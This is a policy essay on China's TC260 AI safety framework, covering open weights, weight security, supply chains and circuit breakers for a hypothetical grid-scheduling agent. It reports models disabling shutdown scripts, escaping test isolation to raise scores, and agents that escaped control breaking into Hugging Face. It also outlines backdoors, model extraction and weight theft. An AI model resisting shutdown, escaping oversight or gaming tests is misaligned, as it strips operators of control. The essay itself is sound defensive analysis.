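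Checking people's identities before they download doesn't solve this, since one dishonest recipient can leak the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Licence terms are also weak, since a dishonest user can ignore them. The original licence for DeepSeek-V3 banned military use, among other things, and DeepSeek switched to the MIT licence for later versions in 2025. Neither licence would have helped DeepSeek find a user who broke its terms.

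A large model's size partly limits who can run it. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, too much for ten Nvidia H200 chips to hold with enough memory left to run the model. Most people who want to use it will have to rent machines from cloud companies, which could check identities and watch for abuse. But these companies normally don't see what their customers run, and a determined group could buy the hardware or choose a smaller model.

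Many honest users choose open models to avoid the developer's control. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that organisations of every size can adapt open models while keeping ownership of their data environments. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines, for example, has good reason to avoid a service that logs every question.

### Flaws that spread to derived models

Open weights also spread defects. By 2025 Alibaba counted more than 100,000 models derived from its Qwen family. If a base model has a backdoor or a weakness that a certain prompt exploits, many models derived from it may share the flaw, and an attacker can practise on the public base model before attacking a product built on it.

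Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. TC260 warned of inherited defects and said open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its only countermeasure was to assess the spread of flaws, which would not repair them, and Sheehan and Singer found it unsatisfying.

In a workable assessment, the developer would collect the attacks that succeed against the base model, fine-tune copies of it for a few ordinary purposes such as customer service and coding, and run the attacks again on the copies. It would also look for new weaknesses. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that even harmless fine-tuning data could weaken a model's refusals, so a derived model can be less safe than the base model without anyone intending it. The developer would then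 publish the results so that companies building on the model know what to fix, but it has no list of those companies and can't make them act.

In version 3.0, TC260 groups the removable safeguards of open models and the hard-to-audit safeguards of closed models under a single risk. In an interview about the new version, CCTV News said it sets red lines and prohibited acts for downloading and using open models. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the framework also calls for stronger management of open-source ecosystem safety. A ban on certain uses shows honest companies what is prohibited, but enforcing it against anyone else requires tracing that open weights make impossible.

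### The Chinese case for openness

The government has strong reasons to accept this. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China, though he also warned about AI in the same speech. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. It also says China gains because open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may win goodwill while American companies keep even their older models closed. DeepSeek argues that openness speeds up research, drives economic innovation and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews.

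The argument about inspection is good, since several of the checks on weapons knowledge and hidden features need access to the weights. But inspection helps most before release, because nobody can recall released weights if a later inspection finds a problem.

In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts had warned a regulatory shift might be imminent. The export controls that China proposed in October have so far moved in the opposite direction, and Concordia AI headed its analysis of them "not the end of open weight". According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies but exempts those already public through open-source releases, and it leaves out foreigners' access through apps and programming interfaces. It would therefore do little to trace end use abroad in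 either of DeepSeek's channels.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can keep some control by offering a model as a service before publishing the weights. The company can watch how people misuse the model, fix what it can, and still decide to keep the weights private. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Concordia AI's newsletter reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, in September 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for making tiered release the general rule, with each model's openness depending on its demonstrated safety and its risk in context. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the need for stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in regulation.

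A delay achieves little unless the developer sets conditions for the next stage. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that sets such conditions, requiring separate approvals for hosted service and for open weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports restrictions on opening the weights. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading closed models.

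The comparison is sensible, since publishing a model no more dangerous than one already available adds little risk. But like Moonshot's rule on hacking ability, it becomes looser as competitors release stronger models. If Moonshot publishes a model slightly more dangerous than DeepSeek's last one, DeepSeek can match it and pass its own test, and Moonshot can then do the same.

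## Securing the software, hardware and supply chain

Releasing a model in stages works only if nobody steals the weights before the last stage. Preventing theft depends on secure servers, software and suppliers, which TC260 covers in three clauses of version 1.0. Under clause 4.1.3(b), companies should find and reduce risks on platforms that host many models, so that attacks don't spread from the platform to the models. Clause 4.1.3(c) is about running computing platforms and AI services safely and without interruption. In clause 4.1.3(d), TC260 asks companies to consider the security of their chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources, to track flaws in hardware and software, and to make "timely repair".

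A security engineer with no AI experience would recognise all of this and know how to test much of it. But the risks have grown since, and in version 3.0 TC260 warns that weak infrastructure could let attackers alter models, steal weights or hijack training runs.

### What ordinary security testing covers

China already grades and inspects ordinary computer systems under its multi-level protection scheme, which the Cybersecurity Law makes compulsory. Operators place each system on one of five levels according to the harm its failure would cause. The standard GB/T 22239 sets controls for the first four levels, and licensed testing companies inspect level 3 systems every year.

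These routine controls matter a great deal to AI companies. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password, containing more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. An ordinary scan would have found it, and DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. CAICT's argument that traditional management methods fit AI poorly applies to hallucination, but much less to exposed databases.

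Each system clause has at least one established test:

| Clause in 1.0 | Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3(b), shared platforms | Attack one customer's account from another | A model that breaks out by itself |
| 4.1.3(c), continuity | Switch off some servers and time the recovery | A failure that hits every site at once |
| 4.1.3(d), software | Compare the list of components with databases of known flaws | A flaw or backdoor that nobody has reported |
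| 4.1.3(d), chips | Check the signatures on the chip's built-in software | A change to the circuits |

Wiz ran a version of the platform test in 2024 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Wiz's researchers uploaded a malicious model and used it to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, from which they could have reached other customers' private models.

The "uninterrupted" service in clause 4.1.3(c) needs a numerical target. A service that runs 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, compared with 53 minutes at 99.99%. Training cannot avoid interruptions entirely. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Its engineers saved the model's state often and restarted quickly, so a sensible requirement for training would limit the work lost per failure.

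### What AI adds

A trained model is a set of files that fits on a few disks, even when training it cost a fortune. Anyone who copies those files has the model and can remove its refusals. This can happen without a break-in. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed copy of one of its models. Users can also extract part of a model by asking it questions. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models could be recovered for under $20 using only the public interface. A firewall doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can be a paying customer.

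Opening a model file can also run malicious code. Many developers used to share weights in a format called pickle, which lets a file's author include any program to run when the file is opened. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. A newer format, safetensors, prevents files from running code by storing only numbers, but those numbers may still contain a trained-in backdoor. Future of Privacy Forum's *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity* lists malicious weights and corrupted open-source components together as ways to hijack the model supply chain. Inspectors have to treat them separately, because scanners are fairly good at finding malicious code but none reliably finds a trained-in backdoor. Wang, the CAC official, complained about the lack of a test for components, and backdoors are the hardest case.

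Agents make bad components more dangerous because they act on what their tools return. In September 2025 Koi Security reported on a free add-on that let agents send email. Its first fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the sixteenth secretly copied every message to an outside address. A single check before installing an earlier version would have missed this. It is safer to lock each tool to a version with a known hash, review every update before accepting it, and give the agent as few permissions as possible. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes how agents can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks, but notes that critical infrastructure and defence organisations increasingly use them too.

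The attacker may also be the model itself. In version 3.0, TC260 mentions models that exploited flaws in their test environment, escaped its isolation and broke into real outside systems to get a better test score. Clause 4.1.3(b) of version 1.0 covers malicious acts aimed at the platform. Developers who assume that such acts come from outside may monitor the platform's perimeter closely but pay little attention to the models it hosts.

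### The draft guide of January 2026

In January 2026, TC260's secretariat released a draft practice guide for comment, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). It is the general part of a planned series on the safe use of AI, with guides for particular industries to follow. It isn't binding, but regulators and outside testers may use it as a reference. The drafting organisations include two of China's largest state banks, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the CAC centre where Wang works, and the named drafters include a Wang Zhiwei.

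Under the guide, a company first grades its planned AI application on the five risk levels, then rates the security maturity of each organisation that will build or run it. If an organisation's maturity level is below the application's risk level, the organisation must improve or the company must replace it. This applies the dynamic balance that the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described to CCTV News, with stricter measures where the risk is higher.

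This rule is better than most of the framework because a company could fail it. But for the maturity ratings, the draft refers only to "relevant" national standards without giving their numbers, although it does so for nearly all the other standards it cites. Until TC260 specifies those standards, two assessors could give the same contractor different ratings.

The draft guide is more concrete about components than version 1.0. Developers who build on open-source material should audit the code and frameworks they use and repair any flaws they find. Before deployment, the company should test its hardware, software and third-party tools to make sure they contain no known, exploitable flaws that are unrepaired. It should also keep a system for tracing flaws and guarding against backdoors that suppliers might plant. For applications that make major decisions, testers should also look for backdoors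 in the model, though the draft suggests no method.

"No known exploitable flaw" is a clear standard that an inspector can check using a list of the product's components, known as a software bill of materials (SBOM). The draft includes SBOM in its table of abbreviations but never uses it in a clause. Much also depends on what counts as "exploitable". A flaw in a part of a library that the product never calls may be harmless, and a company under time pressure will be tempted to classify many flaws this way.

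The protective measures vary with where the application runs:

| Where it runs | Main measures in the draft guide |
|---|---|
| Public cloud | Encrypt data in storage and in transit, isolate the running software, keep audit logs |
| Private cloud | Classify data by sensitivity, set separate permissions for computing, storage and applications |
| Own servers | Firewall, intrusion detection, malware protection, strict access control |
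| Phones and other devices | Keep user data on the device, or get consent and assess the impact before sending it out |

For highly sensitive uses of the public cloud, TC260 also recommends confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. This would protect weights as well as customer records, though the draft doesn't mention that benefit. The only clause that names weight files requires a company retiring an application to dispose of the weights, training data, settings and scripts so that nobody can restore or load them.

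### How well to guard the weights

RAND, a US research organisation, published the best-known scale for protecting weights in 2024. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues described 38 ways to steal a model and defined five security levels by the attacker each one should withstand. GB/T 22239 also describes an attacker for each of its first four levels, so the two scales fit side by side up to that point:

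| Level | RAND: attacker to withstand | RAND: attacker's budget, up to | GB/T 22239: attacker to withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Individuals with few resources |
| 2 | One skilled professional | $10,000 | Small outside groups with few resources |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Organised outside groups with considerable resources |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million | State-level and hostile organisations with ample resources |
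| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | $1 billion | Not published |

The top security level is very demanding. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists attack routes including bribery, extortion, armed break-ins, signals that leak from equipment, and suppliers with access to information.

American developers have included security levels in some of their safety rules. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) recommends roughly RAND's level 2 for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. Anthropic uses its own scale. In May 2025 it adopted protections meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, though not the most capable state attackers. These included requiring two people to approve access to model weights and limiting how fast data can leave the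 servers.

The speed limit works because answers contain far less data than the model's weights. A server that writes 5,000 tokens a second sends out about 20 kilobytes a second. At that rate, copying the 1.4 terabytes of compressed Kimi K3 weights would take more than two years. A thief who controlled 100 such servers would need eight days, so the company has to limit and watch the total data leaving the data centre.

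TC260 set no security level for weights in version 1.0 of the framework or in the draft guide. The closest equivalent is the protection scheme for ordinary systems, which an appendix to the guide tells companies to follow. A developer could put the servers that hold its weights at level 4, but neither document assigns them a level, and the operator makes the first assessment. TC260 could close much of this gap with one sentence assigning a level to any system that holds unreleased weights of models above a set capability. It would still need controls designed for weights, such as the limit on outgoing data, because GB/T 22239 protects systems in general, whereas RAND's levels are designed to protect weights.

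Chinese developers might reply that they publish their weights anyway, which is a fair point for old models but a weaker one for a model that a company has held back because it is too dangerous to release. METR's example framework, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), calls for encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored access by staff and guarding against insiders, but drops these requirements for models weaker than one already available as open weights. Under a rule like this, each strong Chinese release reduces the number of models that anyone has to guard.

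Published weights still need protection against tampering. A user who downloads a popular model from a site that hosts copies can't tell whether someone has altered it. If the developer signs a hash of the files, anyone can check the download in minutes. The draft guide doesn't include this measure, though it would be easy to require and test.

### "Timely" repair in 2026

Clause 4.1.3(d) depends on companies repairing flaws at least as fast as attackers can use them. That became much harder in 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, or over 300 a day. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the recorded vulnerabilities, or some 1,400.

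Software flaws have become easier to find, but repairs haven't kept up. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a repair rate of about 4%. The true rate may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. But even if it were five times as high, about four in five flaws would still be open. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

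The maintainers are often volunteers. If checking, fixing and testing took two hours per report, the 4,866 open reports would take one person more than five years of full-time work. Each fix then has to reach every product that contains the software. If nobody has written a fix, a Chinese company that uses an open-source library can't repair the flaw "in time" unless it can write its own fix or switch off the affected feature.

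Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days, but the rules require only that repairs be prompt. GB/T 22239 likewise has operators fix known flaws promptly after adequate testing. Version 1.0 of the framework adds a plan for sharing information about flaws and threats, and faster warnings help, though users still need a patch to install. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV News that industry bodies could pass incident reports to user organisations and security vendors.

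A rule that treated all 100,000 flaws alike would waste most of the effort. In 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA started a public list of flaws that attackers were already using and gave federal agencies two weeks, by default, to fix each new one. TC260 could do the same, with a shorter deadline for systems that face the internet. To check compliance, an inspector could pick 50 listed flaws that affected the company's products in the past year and compare each listing date with the company's update log. If the company met the deadline every time, the inspector could be 95% confident that it does so in at least 94% of cases.

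Two weeks may already be too long. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), from Dubai's financial regulator, warns of a "narrowing response window" and has a section on "time to verified exposure reduction". The latter would make a good definition of repair time, which would then end when someone has checked that the system is no longer exposed. That may be days after the supplier issues an update.

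None of these measures works well for a flaw in the model itself. A software update changes a few lines, and a test can confirm the fix, but retraining a model to resist one jailbreak changes parameters throughout the model and may weaken it elsewhere. For a hosted model, updating the classifiers is probably the closest thing to a prompt fix.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Reducing the number of flaws is a better way to keep up with repairs. Ordinary testing runs a program on some inputs and looks for failures, but it can't cover every input. A program that reads just eight bytes has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

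Formal verification used to take too much expert labor for nearly everyone. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

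Each proof covers only the properties and conditions in its statement. For a library used with RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error happens when a program reads or writes outside the memory it is entitled to use. Ruling out such errors is valuable, since Microsoft reported in 2019 that they accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year. The proof does not cover larger inputs or multiple threads. It also does not show that the library behaves correctly, since a program can grant access to the wrong person without any memory error.

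A proof also applies only to the version of the code that was checked. In the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems, someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, then added a backdoor to the packaged releases in early 2024. Part of the malicious code was missing from the public source that reviewers would normally read. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual. A proof about the public source would not have caught it unless someone had also checked that the package came from that source.

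Unlike the other evidence in this field, a proof can be checked without trusting the company or the AI that wrote it, because an inspector can rerun the checker on the exact code in the product. The hard part is reading the proved statement to judge whether it guarantees anything useful. TC260 could ask for such proofs first in the libraries that handle untrusted files and network traffic, where a memory error does the most harm. The proofs wouldn't cover the model's own behaviour, because nobody can yet state precisely what a chatbot should never do.

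### Export restrictions as a supply chain risk

TC260 uses "supply chain security" to cover both the risk that a supplier delivers something harmful and the risk that it stops delivering. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that certain countries might use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools, and it added services in version 3.0. TC260 does not name the countries, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

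The two problems sometimes involve the same chip. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the US rules. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Outsiders could not easily verify this, since a chip of that generation has about 80 billion transistors and its maker keeps the design secret. Inspectors can check the chip's built-in software and monitor what it sends over a network, but they would miss a hidden circuit that stays inactive during the test.

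Engineers can reduce the effects of a chip shortage. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had slowed the connections between these chips to comply with US rules, so DeepSeek designed the model and its software to send less data between them. A company can also write its software to run on chips from more than one maker. An inspector can test this by asking for the service to run on the second type of chip for a day, then comparing the speed and the answers. Keeping spare parts and local copies of essential software also gives a company more time to respond to a shortage.

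Technical countermeasures do not increase the supply of chips. In *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) list supply chain risk, hardware bottlenecks and an incomplete, heavily dependent software stack among five main challenges for the country's AI computing. They mostly propose industrial policy, starting with greater self-reliance, followed by domestic technology, common standards and an open hardware and software ecosystem. TC260 included similar ideas among the governance measures in version 1.0, where clause 5.5 calls for more diverse supply and joint development of AI chips, frameworks and software. Under clause 4.1.2(f), TC260 also expects Chinese companies to comply with export controls when they provide models abroad.

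Self-reliance can conflict with security. Fewer people have looked for flaws in new domestic software than in software used around the world, and a company that changes suppliers in a hurry has less time to test. Staying with a foreign supplier is also risky, because a cut-off stops repairs as well as deliveries. When the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, it issued temporary licences that allowed, among other things, security updates for phones already in use. The last of these licences expired in August 2020.

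## Emergency shutdown and human control

Companies also need to be able to cut off their own AI systems. In version 1.0, TC260 asked for this in a single sentence in clause 4.2.4(b), which says AI systems in key sectors should have efficient emergency controls. These sectors include government departments, critical infrastructure and fields that directly affect public safety or health. The pairing table matches this clause to the most extreme risk in the document, which is that future AI might gather outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for power.

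The clause would help if a hospital's AI system went wrong, but it would help much less with the risk it is meant to address. An AI capable of posing that risk would probably first appear on a developer's own servers, and the clause doesn't list AI laboratories among the key sectors. TC260 also didn't say what the controls should do. Under another, more useful guideline in version 1.0, organisations in key sectors should not rely on AI alone for decisions, and should be able to switch quickly to people or traditional methods after an accident.

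### From emergency controls to circuit breakers

TC260 added circuit breakers and one-click control in version 2.0, which at least names specific mechanisms. Sheehan and Singer's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also quotes a requirement that humans keep final authority over decisions. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the description of the risk also became more dramatic, with AI making a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it starts acquiring resources. A commentary on the CAC's website linked the new principle of preventing loss of control to human survival.

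Not all official advisers considered loss of control urgent. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China*.

In version 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports that some models kept working after users ordered them to shut down, for instance by changing or disabling the shutdown script. It lists this behavior among the model risks, alongside hallucination, and puts escape from human control among the derivative risks. Engineers can therefore work on models that ignore a stop command without first settling whether AI will ever seize power.

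Principle 1.5 of version 3.0 calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. President Xi Jinping had used nearly the same words in July. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction will exceed their foresight and control.

On 10 September 2026, four days before the release, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter that the CAC had flagged loss-of-control risks, along with risks from combining AI and biology. The timing may have been partly diplomatic, since China and the United States were about to hold talks in which AI would be a major topic. But the CAC had already issued joint guidelines on agents in May. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper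 behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions.

Those four abilities cover much of what a circuit breaker needs. The guidelines give less detail on when an operator must use them. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report includes limits on autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms" but focuses on nearer-term problems such as data leaks.

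### Deciding what counts as loss of control

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of loss of control in Chinese writing on AI. The glossary starts from the ordinary meaning of control, which requires people to assess something accurately and correct its course. Loss of control can then mean that a system no longer follows the rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it. A circuit breaker is useful when a system has stopped following the rules or people's wishes but people can still shut it down.

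Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI models, grades loss of control by severity. Roughly, a "deviation" does limited harm, "bounded" loss of control does severe harm that people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control cannot be contained. A circuit breaker might deal with the first two, but it would be too late for the third.

Operators need warning signs they can measure. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) adapts the indicators and warnings used in intelligence work. Its indicators include actions to avoid shutdown, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. Unauthorised acquisition is the easiest to turn into a trigger, because software can log every request for a permission the agent doesn't have. Drift has no clear starting point, so an operator would have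 to rerun a fixed set of tests every week and compare the results with those from launch.

### An agent that schedules power

Suppose an AI agent schedules a province's electricity, deciding every 15 minutes how much each power station and battery should produce. Supply has to match demand from second to second, but simple automatic equipment corrects small errors, so the agent only plans ahead. An emergency shutdown mechanism, or "circuit breaker", for this agent needs a trigger, monitoring, someone with authority to act, a way to halt the agent and a safe state afterwards, and each of these can fail.

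The most obvious trigger for the breaker is the grid's frequency, which drops when supply falls short. China's large grids run at 50 hertz and normally stay within 0.2 hertz of it. But the agent could do damage while the frequency stays normal, for example by selling battery power that the grid keeps in reserve. The breaker therefore also needs to trip if the reserve falls below a set minimum or the agent sends a forbidden command.

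The agent makes 96 schedules a day, or about 35,000 a year. A trigger that wrongly fires on one schedule in 1,000 would stop the agent about 35 times a year. At one in 100,000, the trigger would stop the agent about once every three years, but a trigger that tolerant would probably miss more real faults.

A badly chosen limit can make a crisis worse. In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that closed trading for the day when a major share index fell 7%. The index reached the limit on the first trading day and again three days later, and many analysts blamed investors who rushed to sell before the halt. Regulators suspended the breaker that week. Electricity traders who saw reserves nearing the agent's limit could react the same way.

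Suppose one battery site can supply 1,000 megawatts for two hours. If a monitor checks the reserves once an hour, the agent could use up half the battery before anyone notices. The monitor also needs its own data, because if it uses the same faulty demand forecast as the agent, it will approve the agent's mistakes.

An engineer who has to call a manager about an alarm at three in the morning may lose half an hour. The company should let any engineer on shift stop the agent without asking, require two senior people to approve a restart, and promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm.

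The term "one-click control" leaves open who may trigger a shutdown. If the model's developer controls it, shutting down a utility's system could also cut off a hospital that uses the same model. The developer couldn't shut down a copy that the utility had downloaded and ran itself.

Ending the agent's program stops new plans, but power stations may keep following the last instructions they received, and smaller programs the agent started may keep running. It is more reliable to have the control centre's gateway reject every command signed with the agent's key and cancel those still waiting. The gateway should run on a machine where the agent has no account, so that the agent can't alter it as some models altered their shutdown scripts.

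A chatbot is usually safe once it stops answering, but a power grid still needs a schedule after its AI scheduling agent stops. If the agent stops in the early evening, when demand is rising by 3,000 megawatts an hour, and the power stations hold their last output, the shortfall will reach 750 megawatts after 15 minutes and use up a 2,000-megawatt reserve after 40. Dispatchers or the older scheduling software must take over before then, so the utility has to keep that software running and its dispatchers in practice.

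Slow monitoring also leaves less time for this. If the battery site makes up half the reserve and the agent empties it before anyone intervenes, the remaining 1,000 megawatts will last only 20 minutes.

Some failures happen too fast for people to intervene. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, which had nothing to do with AI, Spain lost about 15,000 megawatts of generation in five seconds. Only automatic protection equipment can respond at that speed, so a utility should not let an AI agent change that equipment's settings.

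Unnecessary stops are expensive too. Suppose the agent's schedules cut fuel costs by 1% and fuel costs 300 yuan per megawatt-hour. A day without the agent then costs

60,000 × 24 × 300 × 0.01 ≈ 4.3 million yuan

If each of the 35 false stops lasted a day, the utility would lose about 150 million yuan a year. That is small compared with the cost of a provincial blackout, but the loss recurs every year and a blackout may never happen, so managers will be tempted to loosen the limits that trigger a stop. An inspector should ask for a record of every change to those limits since launch.

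### What a final decision requires

A dispatcher could approve every schedule before it takes effect, so that humans keep the final decision. But if a new schedule arrives every 15 minutes with instructions for 200 power stations and batteries, the dispatcher must approve 19,200 instructions a day, with 4.5 seconds to check each one. In practice, the dispatcher would approve whatever the agent proposed, despite formally having the final decision.

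Human control would work better if people set the limits and reviewed only unusual schedules, such as those that differ by more than 3% from the older software's plan. In version 1.0, TC260 asked organisations in key sectors to record cases where people reject an AI's decision. That record is useful but ambiguous, because a year without rejections could mean that the agent is excellent or that the dispatchers have stopped checking. An inspector can find out which by putting faulty schedules into a training simulator and counting how many the dispatchers reject.

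### The 2025 guide to AI incidents

In September 2025, the same month it released version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 published a guide to AI emergency response that covers how to classify and respond to incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the guide creates procedural and institutional foundations but only briefly mentions frontier risks, which come with the most capable models.

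An incident's classification determines who learns about it and how soon. China grades ordinary network security incidents on four levels, largely by the damage they do. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report incidents in the upper three levels within an hour. A blackout would rank high on this scale, but an AI agent's failed attempt to disable its shutdown script might not rank at all because it would do no damage, even though it would be an important warning.

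Aviation collects reports of near misses. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, controllers and mechanics since 1976, and now receives around 100,000 reports a year. TC260 could add a near-miss category for AI, using indicators such as a system's attempt to avoid shutdown or obtain permissions, whether or not harm followed.

Responders also need to choose their tools in advance, because a utility that discovered during an incident that its AI model was poorly suited to the work would lose hours. After OpenAI agents that had escaped their controls broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the intrusion. According to The Straits Times, more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

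### What a drill would measure

CCTV News reports that version 3.0 expects companies to be able to detect, locate and deal with problems, and quotes Li Yangchun as saying that emergency tests should run through the whole process. A drill would produce figures for this. For the grid agent, it could work as follows:

| Part | What testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Replay a year of real schedules with faulty ones added | False stops, and share of faulty schedules caught |
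| Monitoring | Give a false demand forecast to the agent | Minutes until the alarm |
| Authority | Set off an unannounced alarm on a night shift | Minutes until someone orders a stop |
| Halting | Order a stop while a schedule is changing | Commands that power stations accept afterwards |
| Safe state | Hand over to the older software as demand rises | Minutes until it takes control, and reserve left |

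Testers can run most of this on a simulator, then try the handover on the real grid when demand is low. The time limits should depend on the grid. If the reserve lasts 40 minutes, a 35-minute handover leaves little margin.

Occasional successful drills are weak evidence. After 20 drills without a failure, the utility can be 95% confident only that the breaker fails less than about 14% of the time. Lowering that limit below 5% takes 59 drills without a failure, more than one a week for a year. The utility can run hundreds of simulated drills on software but not on night-shift staff, so for staff it should track how long each response took as well as whether it succeeded. It should also repeat the drill after every update to the agent.

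### Thresholds at the leading laboratories

A circuit breaker stops a system that is already in use. The leading American laboratories also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a US non-profit, lists a framework for each of five American companies and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek has since published its release policy.

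OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets unusually specific thresholds. A model reaches one threshold for "critical" ability in AI self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework defines a trigger and a response, which TC260's circuit breakers lack, but outsiders can't check whether a model has reached the threshold without the company's internal research data.

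Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or stop them (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The company added "tracked" capability levels to its "critical" ones in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes the new levels but argues that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

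In an October 2026 outside review of these judgments, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because their capabilities were limited.

If limited capability keeps the risk low, the risk may rise with each stronger model, and the developer will need good monitoring to notice. Chinese developers probably rely on limited capability at least as much, and Concordia AI found in May that their safeguards against loss of control had stagnated. A breaker that passes every drill with this year's agent could fail with a more capable one, so a utility should treat each new model as a new system and restrict its permissions at first.
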